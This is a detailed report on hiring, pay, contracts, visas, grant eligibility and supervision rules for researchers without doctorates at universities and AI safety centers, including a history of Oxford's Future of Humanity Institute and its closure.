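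The advert's degree requirement is lower than the university-wide standard for the rank, which is a master's, or a bachelor's with at least three years of research experience. This doesn't seem to be one group's mistake, because UC Berkeley's *Assistant Specialist* (2025), a December advert from Sanjit Seshia's lab, has the same mismatch. Seshia is a Berkeley professor who works on proving that computer systems are safe. His lab's advert, for a programmer to build virtual environments where people and robots train together, required a bachelor's and only preferred a master's.

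There are two likely explanations. One is that the contract is loosely worded. It says that Assistant Specialists "should" have expertise consistent with four to six years of training or experience, and gives the two qualifications as examples, so a generous reader could count a four-year computer science degree as four years of training. The other is that the advert only sets the condition for staying in the pool, and the lab has to show later that the person it chose fits the rank. A new graduate might then pass the screening but find that the lab can't appoint them as an Assistant Specialist. The simplest way to find out whether three years of research experience is a condition is to email the lab.

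The University of California, including Berkeley, also hires non-academic research staff, whom UCSF's chart compares with Specialists. Staff research associates, who mostly run laboratory experiments, can qualify through a combination of education and experience, without a particular degree. They may suggest new methods but don't have the final say on what a project investigates or whether its results are valid. The Specialist title is better for someone who wants to be known as a researcher, because the university expects Specialists to seek recognition in their field.

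### Research posts at other universities

Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, similarly separates posts for people with and without doctorates. Its postdoctoral posts, described in *Postdoctoral AI Researchers*, are for candidates who finished a PhD within the last two years. One of these posts, listed in Harvard University's *Postdoctoral AI Researcher in AI/ML for Foundation Models, Scientific Applications* (2026), pays $100,000 a year.

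People with a bachelor's or master's can apply to be Kempner AI Fellows instead. Harvard University's *Fellow in AI/ML for Cellular and Protein Computational Biology* offers a year of research directed by one of the institute's investigators, renewable for up to three years in total. Harvard University's *Fellow in AI/ML for NeuroAI and Computational Neurobiology* (2026) pays $54,600 to $60,060, a little over half of what the postdoc earns. These fellowships apply machine learning to biology, so they would suit a future safety researcher mainly as training in working with large models. Unlike California's Specialists, fellows have no higher rank to move into after three years.

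British universities, including Cambridge, tend to require a PhD for research associates but not for research assistants. Someone who has submitted a thesis but not yet received the degree typically starts as a research assistant and becomes a research associate once the degree is awarded.

Job titles can be misleading, though. Northeastern University's Kostas Research Institute, which does applied research and development, accepts a bachelor's or master's degree for a post advertised as *Research Scientist*. The advert's text calls it "Research & Development (R&D) Engineer" and describes a software engineer who works on projects such as autonomous systems and sensors. The institute's *Senior Research Scientist* post has almost the same description and also accepts a bachelor's or master's. Neither job has much in common with leading research at CHAI. Applicants without doctorates are therefore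 better off searching by duties and qualifications, because a filter for "research scientist" will return some jobs open to them among many that aren't, and will miss most engineering jobs.

### What research engineers do

Two Princeton adverts from 2026 show how much the work can vary under one job title. In January, Princeton Language and Intelligence, an initiative whose aims include making large AI models safer and easier to understand, advertised for a research engineer. Princeton University's *Research Software Engineer II* (2026) lists helping to run experiments, analyzing the results and co-authoring papers as possible duties. The engineer would also maintain the shared code that researchers use to train and prompt models, write documentation, and work with the staff who run the university's computing cluster.

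Princeton University's *Research Software Engineer II* (2026), which its AI Lab advertised in May, puts more emphasis on service. The lab supports research across the university, and the engineer meets researchers from many disciplines, finds out what they need and builds it. Much of the advert concerns good software practice, such as readable code and version control. It mentions publications only as something the lab values in an applicant.

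The *Senior ML Research Engineer* at Harvard University's Kempner Institute has a similar supporting role at a more senior level, though the vacancy has now closed. The engineer advises researchers on their software, builds data pipelines, gets models to run across what Harvard describes as one of the largest academic AI supercomputers, and teaches workshops.

The job most closely tied to AI safety is Principal Research Software Engineer at Northeastern's National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service that lets researchers across the country examine what happens inside large language models. Northeastern asked for experience with machine learning and interpretability research methods. The engineer would build both the system that runs the models and the interface that researchers use. An alumnus of a program such as MATS who has done interpretability research and can also build reliable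 software would have an unusual advantage, because few software engineers or interpretability researchers have both studied the inside of a model and run a service for hundreds of users.

### What engineers need instead of a PhD

Universities mainly ask engineers for years of experience. Princeton Language and Intelligence asks for a bachelor's or master's in a computational field and at least five years as a research software engineer "or equivalent experience". The AI Lab asks for a bachelor's "or equivalent" and at least four years. Both count time in graduate school, in industry or on open-source software, so five years on a PhD and five years at a software company count the same toward this requirement, though the AI Lab lists a master's or PhD among its preferences.

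Harvard didn't name a degree for the Kempner job. It required seven years of "post-secondary education or relevant work experience", so a four-year degree plus three years of work would presumably qualify, as would seven years of relevant work. This is the most open wording among these adverts, but the technical requirements are demanding. Harvard wanted strong experience with machine learning research, a deep understanding of modern model designs, and skill with the specialized chips and software that run them, so a new programmer would have no better chance there than at Princeton.

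New graduates who lack the required years of experience need a different kind of post. Harvard University's *Fellow in Research Engineering, Kempner Institute* (2025) advertises a fellowship that gives them hands-on training in machine learning engineering. California's Junior Specialist rank could serve the same purpose in a lab that needs a programmer. Engineers from technology companies already have the years of experience but may lack the research experience that Princeton Language and Intelligence also requires. Princeton accepts contributions to open-source libraries instead of research experience.

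Authorship matters to anyone who wants to move into research later, and the adverts differ on it. Princeton Language and Intelligence offers the chance to co-author papers, while co-authorship isn't among the core duties at Kempner. Under the 2013 chart at Davis, a Specialist's contributions should merit at least a mention in the acknowledgments, but authorship isn't required. An applicant can get a better idea by checking whether the group's engineers co-authored any of its last ten papers. If they didn't, the applicant may want to ask why before accepting the job.

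There is little evidence on how AI coding agents, which write and test software with limited supervision, have changed these jobs. Princeton and Harvard don't mention them in their adverts and still ask for strong programming skills. Only CHAI, in its advert for a book researcher, discusses AI tools more generally. It expects the researcher to use them well, giving the example of "o3 deep research", an OpenAI product from 2025 that searches the web and writes reports, and to check every claim in their output. This is a guess, but if agents take over more routine programming, engineers may spend more time on similar checks, such as whether an experiment tested what the researchers intended. That would favor applicants who understand the research.

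### Pay and job security

The table gives the pay that universities advertised. Berkeley's figures predate July 2026, when the union contract raised the university's pay scales by 3.5%, so the Assistant Specialist range would now be roughly $65,700 to $73,200.

| Post | Minimum qualification | Advertised pay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant Research Scientist, CHAI, Berkeley | PhD | $124,200–$156,000 | One year, renewable |
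| Assistant Project Scientist, multi-agent safety, Berkeley | PhD | $97,000–$121,800 | One year, renewable |
| Assistant Specialist, CHAI, Berkeley | Bachelor's | $63,500–$70,700 | One year, renewable |
| AI Fellow, Kempner Institute, Harvard | Bachelor's or master's | $54,600–$60,060 | One year, up to three in total |
| Research engineer, Princeton Language and Intelligence | Bachelor's or master's, and five years' experience | $125,000–$140,000 | Three years, renewable |
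| Research engineer, AI Lab, Princeton | Bachelor's or equivalent, and four years' experience | $125,000–$140,000 | Up to three years, renewable |

Engineering pays best for people without doctorates. A Princeton engineer's starting salary is about twice what CHAI offered its Assistant Specialist, and slightly above the bottom of the range for CHAI's research scientist. Part of the difference reflects experience, since Princeton wants four or five years of work experience and CHAI would have considered a recent graduate. Berkeley can also pay above its scales to match the competition.

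Engineers can earn more by managing other engineers. A lead engineer at Princeton Language and Intelligence oversees a team on a renewable three-year term, according to Princeton University's *Lead Research Software Engineer*. A similar job at the AI Lab, listed in a second advert with the same title, pays $160,000 to $177,000 and requires at least ten years' experience. This is a more straightforward promotion than most research staff can expect, though it leads toward management and away from experiments.

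A three-year term also makes it much easier to sign a lease or plan a project than a one-year term does. In California, appointments in all three research series start at a minimum of one year and get longer after the first formal review. Assistant and Associate Specialists who pass that review and are reappointed get at least two years, and full Specialists get at least three.

For a researcher's first eight years in the same series on the same campus, the job ends on the date in the contract unless the university renews it, and the university doesn't have to give a reason. After eight years at half time or more, the university must explain in writing why it isn't renewing the job and give at least 60 days' notice, or pay instead. The reasons can still include a change in what the lab needs or a lack of money, so an engineer with eight years' service can lose the job because a professor's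 grant has ended.

### Visas

Some universities won't sponsor visas for these jobs. Harvard won't sponsor a visa for the senior engineer, according to its advert. According to CHAI's advert for a research scientist, Berkeley won't sponsor a new H-1B petition for an applicant abroad if it would have to pay the $100,000 fee that President Trump introduced in September 2025, unless the job description clearly says otherwise.

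A federal judge blocked that fee on June 8, 2026, ruling in favor of 20 Democratic state attorneys general and finding that it was a tax Congress had never authorized. In July an appeals court refused to put the ruling on hold, according to Raymond's *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). Trump nevertheless extended the order in September, and it now runs until September 21, 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reported that the appeals court was still reviewing the June decision and that another court was considering a separate challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce.

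While the block lasts, the government can't collect the fee, so Berkeley's exclusion should have little effect. But a department planning a one-year job may not want to risk the government winning its appeal. The original order also exempted people already in the United States on student visas and those renewing an H-1B. A foreign student finishing a degree at an American university is therefore in a much better position than an equally good engineer applying from abroad.

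Visas can be another obstacle for people without degrees. The US H-1B visa is for jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field, so an advert that relaxes the degree requirement to help Americans with unusual backgrounds can make the job harder to sponsor. Applicants who need a visa should ask about sponsorship before applying, even if the advert doesn't mention it.

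### How a nonprofit hires for similar work

Independent research institutes can be more flexible than universities about degrees. One AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, with more than 30 staff, advertises for research scientists to take over existing projects or start new ones, much as CHAI's scientist would. Its list of what a candidate might have includes either a PhD or several years of research experience in computing or statistics. It pays $120,000 to $190,000, sponsors visas for people who work in its office and hires remotely in most countries.

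The nonprofit can be flexible about degrees because it tests applicants directly. They take a programming test that lasts a little over an hour, have a short call and two interviews, and then usually do one or two weeks of paid trial work, which shows how they handle a real research problem. CHAI asked applicants for a CV, a research statement and the names of three referees. A committee with only those documents has more reason to insist on a PhD.

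Many people can't take two weeks off from their job for a work trial, although this nonprofit says it may find another way to test them. University labs could give applicants a short paid task instead, but that would help someone without a doctorate only if the advert let them apply.

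## How do externally funded centers hire?

Research centers that run on gifts and grants are often more open than academic departments to people without a PhD. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considers research fellow candidates with a master's, a law degree or five years' relevant experience. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative accepts expertise "equivalent" to a doctorate for at least one of its posts. Most jobs at these centers last one to three years. The university is still the employer, so its pay scales and hiring procedures apply. A host department can also stop a well-funded center from hiring, as happened to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Oxford closed in 2024 after 19 years.

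### Who decides what

A donor usually gives the money to the university, under an agreement that specifies its purpose and how long it should last. In March 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended about £4.25 million over four years for a technical program at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. According to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025), the money supports postgraduate students, postdocs and visiting faculty. The donor therefore helped decide what kinds of people the program would pay, but left Oxford to choose the individuals.

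The center's director then turns that purpose into jobs and writes the job descriptions. Directors can usually choose the subject, the seniority, and whether experience can replace a degree. In November 2026, Oxford Martin School's *Vacancies* included two posts with different requirements. The AI Governance Initiative wanted "doctoral-level or equivalent expertise" in a technical area of AI for a researcher who would study how countries could verify an AI agreement. Another program wanted an economist who had a PhD or was close to finishing one. Both were two-year posts on the same grade with almost the same pay, so Oxford's grading system evidently doesn't force a center to insist on the degree.

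Directors have less power over rules that come with a job title. At Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, the director can't waive the PhD requirement for a research scientist. A director who wants to hire someone without a PhD can often pick a title that doesn't require one, though the pay and status may be lower.

Directors can't simply outbid companies either. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* notes that FHI's new hires had to fit into Oxford's pay structure even when donors were generous. The senior version of the verification job pays £50,067 to £59,396, far less than an experienced machine learning engineer could earn at an AI company.

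The university also controls much of the application process. University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk (Oxford AI Governance Initiative)* (2026) told applicants to list every essential and desirable criterion and explain how they met it. University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Law (AI Governance Initiative)* (2026) and University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Geopolitics (AI Governance Initiative)* (2026), for two other posts at the initiative, barred applicants from attaching papers or certificates because Oxford would not consider them. A candidate with a strong paper but no doctorate would have to describe the paper in their statement and explain there why their experience is equivalent to the degree.

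### How the centers compare

None of these centers seems to publish how many of its researchers lack a doctorate, so the table is based on their job adverts, staff lists and histories.

| Center | Main funders | Legal home | Degree wording | Researchers without doctorates | Contract length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, 2005–2024 | James Martin at first, later Open Philanthropy | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | Varied, but appointment panels favored conventional academics | Some, including doctoral students | Two or three years |
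| CSET | Open Philanthropy | School of Foreign Service, Georgetown | For a research fellow, a graduate degree or five years' experience | Number unknown, but most adverts accept a master's | No end date in the adverts |
| AI Governance Initiative | Open Philanthropy, among others | Oxford Martin School | For a verification researcher, "doctoral-level or equivalent expertise" | At least one legal researcher, plus doctoral students | One or two years in 2026 |
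| Alignment of Complex Systems | Not named in its job announcement | Charles University, Prague, though the employer for recent posts is unclear | No degree named in its job announcement | Number unknown | One or two years |

CSET, which studies how AI and other new technologies affect national security, has the most open stated requirements of the four. It asked senior research analyst applicants for a bachelor's and five years' experience in research and policy analysis, or a master's and two years. Research fellows propose and lead projects and supervise junior staff. CSET offers them $100,000 to $120,000, about twice what Oxford pays its verification researcher.

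The requirements don't rise steadily with seniority. CSET's *Frontier AI Research Lead* builds and manages a team that studies the most advanced AI systems, and must have a graduate degree. But for its director of analysis, to whom the frontier lead reports, CSET accepts "equivalent experience" instead. Someone with only a bachelor's could therefore qualify to supervise the frontier lead without qualifying for the lead's job. CSET may not have intended this, and its adverts encourage people who are unsure of their chances to apply.

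CSET also asks would-be research fellows for a CV, a cover letter and a writing sample of at least two pages, rather than a publication list and several reference letters. It prefers policy research written by the applicant alone but accepts a class paper. Candidates for frontier lead send two samples and explain why a recent AI development matters for policy. These requirements help people who write clearly about technical subjects but have no peer-reviewed papers. The jobs are less suitable for someone who wants to run experiments on models, and Georgetown won't sponsor a visa for either one.

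Oxford's AI Governance Initiative has loosened the wording of its job advertisements. When it was new, it advertised two three-year posts, and Oxford Martin School's *Postdoctoral Researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative* asked for a PhD or one close to completion. The postdocs it hires still tend to have the degree. The initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) welcomed two with Oxford doctorates, one on random networks and the other on cause and effect in quantum networks. Two people are a small sample, but the initiative seems more flexible about the subject of a doctorate than about having one.

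People without doctorates do work there in other roles. Seven new doctoral students joined in autumn 2025 to support its technical research. The initiative's director, Robert Trager, also co-leads the Technical Safety and Governance (TSG) Lab, an Oxford engineering group. The lab lists three research assistants and four graduate students alongside two research fellows with doctorates. According to TSG Lab's *Vacancies*, the lab occasionally hires assistants for short projects and welcomes visitors for three to twelve months, though visitors typically bring their own funding.

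Nicholas Caputo moved from such a post to a faculty job. Caputo's CV (2026) lists a law degree from Harvard in May 2024, a research post at the initiative from the same year, and an assistant professorship at Johns Hopkins University's School of Government and Policy from 2026, but no PhD. While at Oxford, Caputo published an article on law and AI alignment in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*. The appointment is more surprising at a public policy school than it would be at a law school, and a machine learning researcher with only a bachelor's degree could not count on the same result. It is unclear from the CV whether the job is on the tenure track.

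Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012, has similar interests to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator, became its founding executive director. Research associates there usually need a doctorate, but applicants without one can look for research assistant posts.

Jan Kulveit, a former FHI researcher, leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague. The group has advertised research jobs on how people might gradually lose influence to AI, on the behavior of language models, and on machine learning. It offered one- or two-year contracts, pay of $80,000 to $300,000, and a choice of Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The announcement doesn't name the employer. Salaries near the top of that range, across three countries, would be very unusual for a Czech university, so another organization probably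 employs at least some of the researchers. Applicants seeking a university job, perhaps for a visa or access to grants, may want to ask which organization will sign the contract.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including threats to its survival. The first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year. A small part of it was enough to pay a few people for three years. Bostrom told Ough he was looking for "brainpower especially", along with a willingness to work on questions with no settled method.

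The fullest account from inside FHI is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Anders Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's first hires, who stayed until the end. Sandberg warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. It describes an institute that had only three salaried researchers besides its director in its early years and wrote papers on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Professors from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so some hires needed work that other academics would understand. Philosophy faculty staff interviewed Sandberg, who explained some neuroscience to them and mentioned a talent for web design.

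AI became a major topic around 2011, when FHI began hiring technical safety researchers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014, brought in much more money. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what FHI had received from private donors, a reinsurance company and Martin's school between 2005 and 2016. FHI peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic.

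FHI also tried to develop its own researchers. Its leaders thought many applicants were too focused on narrow topics, so in 2018 they started a program that paid promising young people to spend two years at the institute. Others got in through administrative work. Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate, began as a volunteer doing basic office tasks and was part of the team when FHI launched its AI governance program in 2017. Sandberg recalls that most of the really successful administrators also joined discussions and helped write papers.

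Bostrom and colleagues cared little about credentials, but Oxford's procedures limited whom they could hire. Sandberg complains that FHI could not hire anyone without a conventional academic background, by which he means postdocs from elite universities. In practice, he writes, this prevented FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups. It was also nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy. The cases of the young researchers and Flynn show that FHI could get around these limits, but mostly for people at the start of their careers.

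FHI hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg defends this policy by saying that firing people at Oxford is "basically impossible", so FHI could take a chance on someone unusual only if the job ended automatically. That is reasonable, and the policy would have helped candidates without a standard CV, but about seven in ten hires had to find another job within three years.

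### Why Oxford closed it

Both sides found the relationship exhausting. FHI's staff joked about a unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the donor and the university had already approved it. Bostrom thought the faculty's approach to hiring suited a department that needs a new specialist in ancient philosophy every 40 years, while his own research plans kept changing.

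The faculty had complaints too. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers. According to Ough, the university criticized staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for traveling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, later wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

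FHI and the faculty also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former FHI assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Another Oxford center, the Global Priorities Institute, did more conventional academic work on big questions about the future and outlasted FHI in the same faculty.

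In late 2020 the university froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. It allowed occasional exceptions, but FHI could rarely replace researchers who left. By June 2022 FHI had only as many staff as in 2017. A large part of the £13.3 million grant went unspent. Kulveit, who had run a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, was offered a grant to expand it, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

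FHI's attempts to fix the problem made it worse. It got Open Philanthropy to ask Oxford's vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, which annoyed the university. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the program for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but criticized his management, including his neglect of relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that it set FHI back by about a year.

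In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for an offensive email about race and intelligence he had sent to a mailing list in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Meanwhile, FHI's senior staff were looking for a way to save the institute. They considered bringing in a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford, but none of these plans succeeded.

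In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure the following March from an IT worker who had come to collect his computer. FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Oxford has given little detail in public. It told Ough that it decided to close FHI after one of its regular reviews of how best to structure its research, and that it recognized the institute's "important contribution". Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI and that the email didn't affect the decision. Oxford hasn't contradicted him. The head of the philosophy faculty declined to be interviewed.

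Most of the detail therefore comes from people who worked at FHI. *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's article, also receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor. But several of the sharpest criticisms of FHI come from its own staff, who had little reason to invent them. Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics, made serious communication mistakes, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too large for one. It is harder to judge whether the freeze was a fair response, because Oxford has never publicly explained it.

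The AI governance program had left by then. It had become the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, under Allan Dafoe, an associate professor at Oxford. In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and the center's status at the university depended on his position there. GovAI became an independent nonprofit that year. Its leaders had already been thinking about leaving, since a nonprofit would have less paperwork and most of the center's members worked outside Oxford. Sandberg says the center left to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions.

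### What applicants gain and risk

Centers can hire faster than departments. Oxford advertised three AI Governance Initiative posts in spring 2026 and planned to hold interviews six to eight weeks later, while a search for a professor takes months. But the initiative also depends on Oxford's administrators, and hiring can become very slow when a center and its host are in conflict, as happened at FHI.

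A center can also take more risk on an unusual candidate, because a bad hire commits it to two years of salary rather than a permanent post. This is probably the main reason centers can relax degree requirements more easily than departments. But short contracts also give little job security to the applicants who benefit most from this flexibility. The 2026 law post at the AI Governance Initiative, for example, lasts only a year.

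The centers' obvious weakness is their dependence on donors. Open Philanthropy launched CSET with $55 million in 2019 and later added $42 million, which together made up nearly all of the center's funding at the time. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported that the second grant would fund the center through 2025. CSET was still recruiting in September 2026, according to its *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, so it has evidently found money to continue. Open Philanthropy has also been a major funder of FHI and of the AI Governance Initiative's technical program, so a researcher who moves from one of these centers to another may still depend on the same foundation.

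Donor funding can also disappear suddenly. In the summer of 2022, some FHI staff were traveling to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large gifts to projects on the long-term future. His business collapsed that autumn after a huge fraud, and the planned gifts were never made.

Even reliable donors can pull researchers away from what they would like to study. FHI worked on insurance risk because a reinsurance company paid for it, though Sandberg found the subject fascinating. He advises anyone starting a similar institute to value long-term money with few conditions over a larger sum with many.

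Host departments also have practical reasons to be wary, because the university is still the employer when a gift runs out. In Britain, people who have worked on successive fixed-term contracts for four years normally become permanent staff unless the employer can justify another temporary contract. A faculty can therefore end up responsible for researchers it didn't choose and whose work it doesn't particularly value. FHI closed because of its host, not because its donors lost interest, so applicants have reason to ask about both the host's support and the donors'.

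Oxford has continued to attract money for AI research since FHI closed. The technical governance program funded in March 2025 is the most relevant to safety, and Toby Ord, one of FHI's best-known researchers, now works at the initiative that runs it. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has moved into a new humanities building paid for by £185 million in gifts from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. Both expand existing centers, which already have a place in the university and people who know how to get a contract approved.

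## Can someone without a doctorate lead projects, hold grants or supervise students?

Someone without a doctorate can lead a research project day to day, but usually needs special permission to be formally in charge of a grant. Universities give that authority automatically to people with certain job titles, most of which normally go to people with PhDs. Funders' requirements vary more. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) doesn't require a doctorate for its ordinary computing grants but does for its CAREER award, and the European Research Council (ERC) requires one for its Starting Grants. Formally supervising PhD students generally requires a faculty title, though many people without such a title supervise students informally.

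### Who can be a principal investigator

The principal investigator (PI) is formally responsible for a grant. At UC Santa Cruz, the PI develops the proposal, answers for the scientific integrity of the work, reports to the funder and certifies the spending. The grant goes to the university, which has to deal with the funder if the PI leaves or misspends the money, so universities are careful about whom they allow to apply.

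All University of California campuses use the same list of job titles that qualify someone to be a principal investigator. *Principal Investigator Eligibility at UCI Health* (Berkowick, 2026) gives the list for researchers at Irvine's medical school. It includes professors who belong to the Academic Senate, and adjunct professors and Professional Researchers who work at least half time. It also includes "Specialists in Cooperative Extension", but not the separate series of Specialists who work in research labs, who are the researchers most likely to lack a PhD.

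Each campus decides how to treat everyone else. The table compares UC San Diego and Santa Cruz, using San Diego's *Eligibility to Submit Proposals for Extramural Support* (2025) and Santa Cruz's published list. A co-PI shares formal responsibility for the grant.

| Job title | UC San Diego | UC Santa Cruz |
|---|---|---|
| Professional Researcher | Automatic | Automatic if paid for at least half time |
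| Project Scientist | Automatic as co-PI with a professor or Professional Researcher, otherwise by exception | By exception |
| Specialist | By exception | "Not eligible" |
| Salaried adjunct professor | Automatic above the rank of instructor | Automatic if paid for at least half time |
| Visiting professor | By exception | By exception |
| Postdoc | By exception | By exception, rarely granted |

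Santa Cruz's rule is surprising because UAW 5810, in its 2022 summary of the new contract, told members that all academic researchers were "now eligible to apply for PI status". But the contract provides only that Specialists "may be eligible to be considered" for exceptional status under local rules, and University of California's *Article 22 Project Scientist Series* (2025) has the same clause for Project Scientists. Santa Cruz lets its vice chancellor for research approve "other appointees" in special circumstances, so a Specialist there could still ask the research office whether it would consider a request.

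At San Diego, the vice chancellor for research can grant an exception if the person is highly qualified, the project is in the university's interest, and the campus can spare the space. The department chair or research unit director submits the case. San Diego asks about the person's qualifications, why the project suits someone in their job, whether they would still have a job if the grant failed, and what would happen to their appointment if it succeeded. It doesn't ask for a particular degree. An approval normally covers one proposal, and a PI who still lacks a qualifying title needs another exception to renew the grant.

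UC San Diego typically approves requests for PI exceptions from Assistant Project Scientists because it wants them to become independent, and it encourages them to request a blanket exception that can last up to two fiscal years. It gives no such assurance to Specialists. Exceptions are harder to get for research engineers on staff contracts, because the university considers it inappropriate for staff to be PIs on traditional research projects. The staff exceptions it gives as examples went to directors and deans for purposes such as student travel and community outreach.

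Other universities have similar procedures. Under Columbia University's *PI Eligibility for Sponsored Projects*, a researcher who needs an exception to be the sole PI must first take an online course on running a grant. Columbia's medical campus never grants blanket exceptions, and the rest of the university grants them only in "truly exceptional cases". UCSF's *Eligibility to Submit Proposals for Extramural Funds (PI Status)* allows exceptions for people with "appropriate academic or professional credentials", so someone with industry experience could qualify.

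A person can also contribute to a grant without being a PI. San Diego doesn't require an exception for a co-investigator, who works on the project without sharing formal responsibility for it. A Specialist could therefore come up with the project, write most of the proposal and run the experiments while a professor serves as PI, but the professor would control the budget and get most of the credit for winning the grant.

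### What funders require

NSF is the main public funder of academic computer science in the United States. Its *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025) covers its core computing programs, through which NSF expects to spend $280 million a year on 400 to 600 grants of up to $1 million each. It lists no restrictions on who may serve as principal investigator (PI). This is a recent change from an earlier call, now archived, which required PIs to have a tenured or tenure-track position or a primary, full-time, paid research or teaching job.

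Applicants still need an employer, because under NSF's general rules on who can apply (*Chapter I*), the researcher's organization submits the proposal and people with no affiliation can't receive direct funding. Both universities and nonprofit research organizations can apply. These rules may change soon. In September, Neely (2026) reported in *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* that NSF had drafted a replacement and finished taking comments on it.

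The CAREER award, which NSF calls its most prestigious for early-career faculty, is much stricter. In slides from an April webinar, NSF (2026) listed the conditions:

- a doctoral degree by the application deadline;
- an untenured assistant professorship, or an equivalent post, of at least half time;
- responsibility for both research and education;
- a letter from the department confirming that the applicant qualifies.

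Professors off the tenure track can sometimes qualify if the university expects their job to last for the five years of the award, but adjuncts can't. A tenure-track professor without a doctorate can't compete for the award either. Departments like their junior professors to win it, which gives them another reason to prefer candidates with PhDs.

The ERC's Starting Grants are for researchers setting up their own teams in Europe. Applicants to the 2027 competition must have defended a PhD in the ten years before January 1, 2027. The previous year's window was two to seven years after the PhD, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. The new rule helps people who finished less than two or more than seven years ago, but not people who never did a PhD. The ERC doesn't treat a medical degree as equivalent to a PhD, so physicians also need a PhD or proof of an appointment that requires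 doctoral equivalency, such as a postdoc.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, accepts equivalent research experience in place of a doctorate for its Future Leaders Fellowships. Both companies and universities can host fellows. A researcher from an AI company could therefore apply without a PhD, though a host would first have to agree to support them.

Funders that specialize in AI safety tend to care more about the project than the applicant's degree. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supports individuals as well as organizations and doesn't generally require a degree. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pays for research at universities, nonprofits and companies. Schmidt Sciences runs open calls for AI safety research alongside its AI2050 fellowships, which mostly go to established academics and promising young professors.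 All three set new terms for each call, so the table shows only their usual practice.

| Funding | Doctorate | Academic title | Host institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, core computing grants | Not required | Not required | Required |
| NSF, CAREER award | Required | Assistant professor or equivalent | Required |
| ERC, Starting Grant 2027 | Required | Not required | Required, in the EU or an associated country |
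| UKRI, Future Leaders Fellowship | Required, or equivalent experience | Not required | Required |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety grants | Not usually required | Not required | Not always required |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety calls | Not usually required | Not usually required | Usually required |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Not usually required | Not required | Required |

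Researchers at a university have to meet their employer's rules as well as the funder's. San Diego's rules apply to any application for outside research money in the university's name, whoever the funder is, so a Specialist there would need the same exception to apply to Coefficient Giving as to NSF. A researcher at a small nonprofit usually needs only the director's agreement, which may be one reason so many people without doctorates lead projects outside universities.

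NSF's standard questions for reviewers also include how well qualified the person or team is to do the work. A reviewer who is used to proposals from professors may hesitate over a PI with a bachelor's degree, even though the rules allow it. NSF doesn't seem to publish success rates by degree, so nobody outside it knows how much the degree matters.

### Supervising doctoral students

Universities treat supervising a PhD thesis as teaching, which research staff are not appointed to do. This restriction applies even to senior researchers with doctorates. UC San Diego's *Professional Research (Research Scientist) Series* (2020) requires a Research Scientist (San Diego's name for a Professional Researcher) to hold an additional, unpaid teaching title before supervising a doctoral thesis, which should relate to the scientist's own research. Without that title, scientists paid entirely from grants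 can still direct students whose work directly serves the grant.

A Specialist has no formal teaching duties either. The union contract allows Specialists to hold a separate teaching appointment, as long as their combined jobs don't exceed full time. But a department would still have to choose someone without a PhD to supervise PhD students, and it nearly always has professors who can. In Britain, research staff often serve as second supervisors, while an established academic takes formal responsibility.

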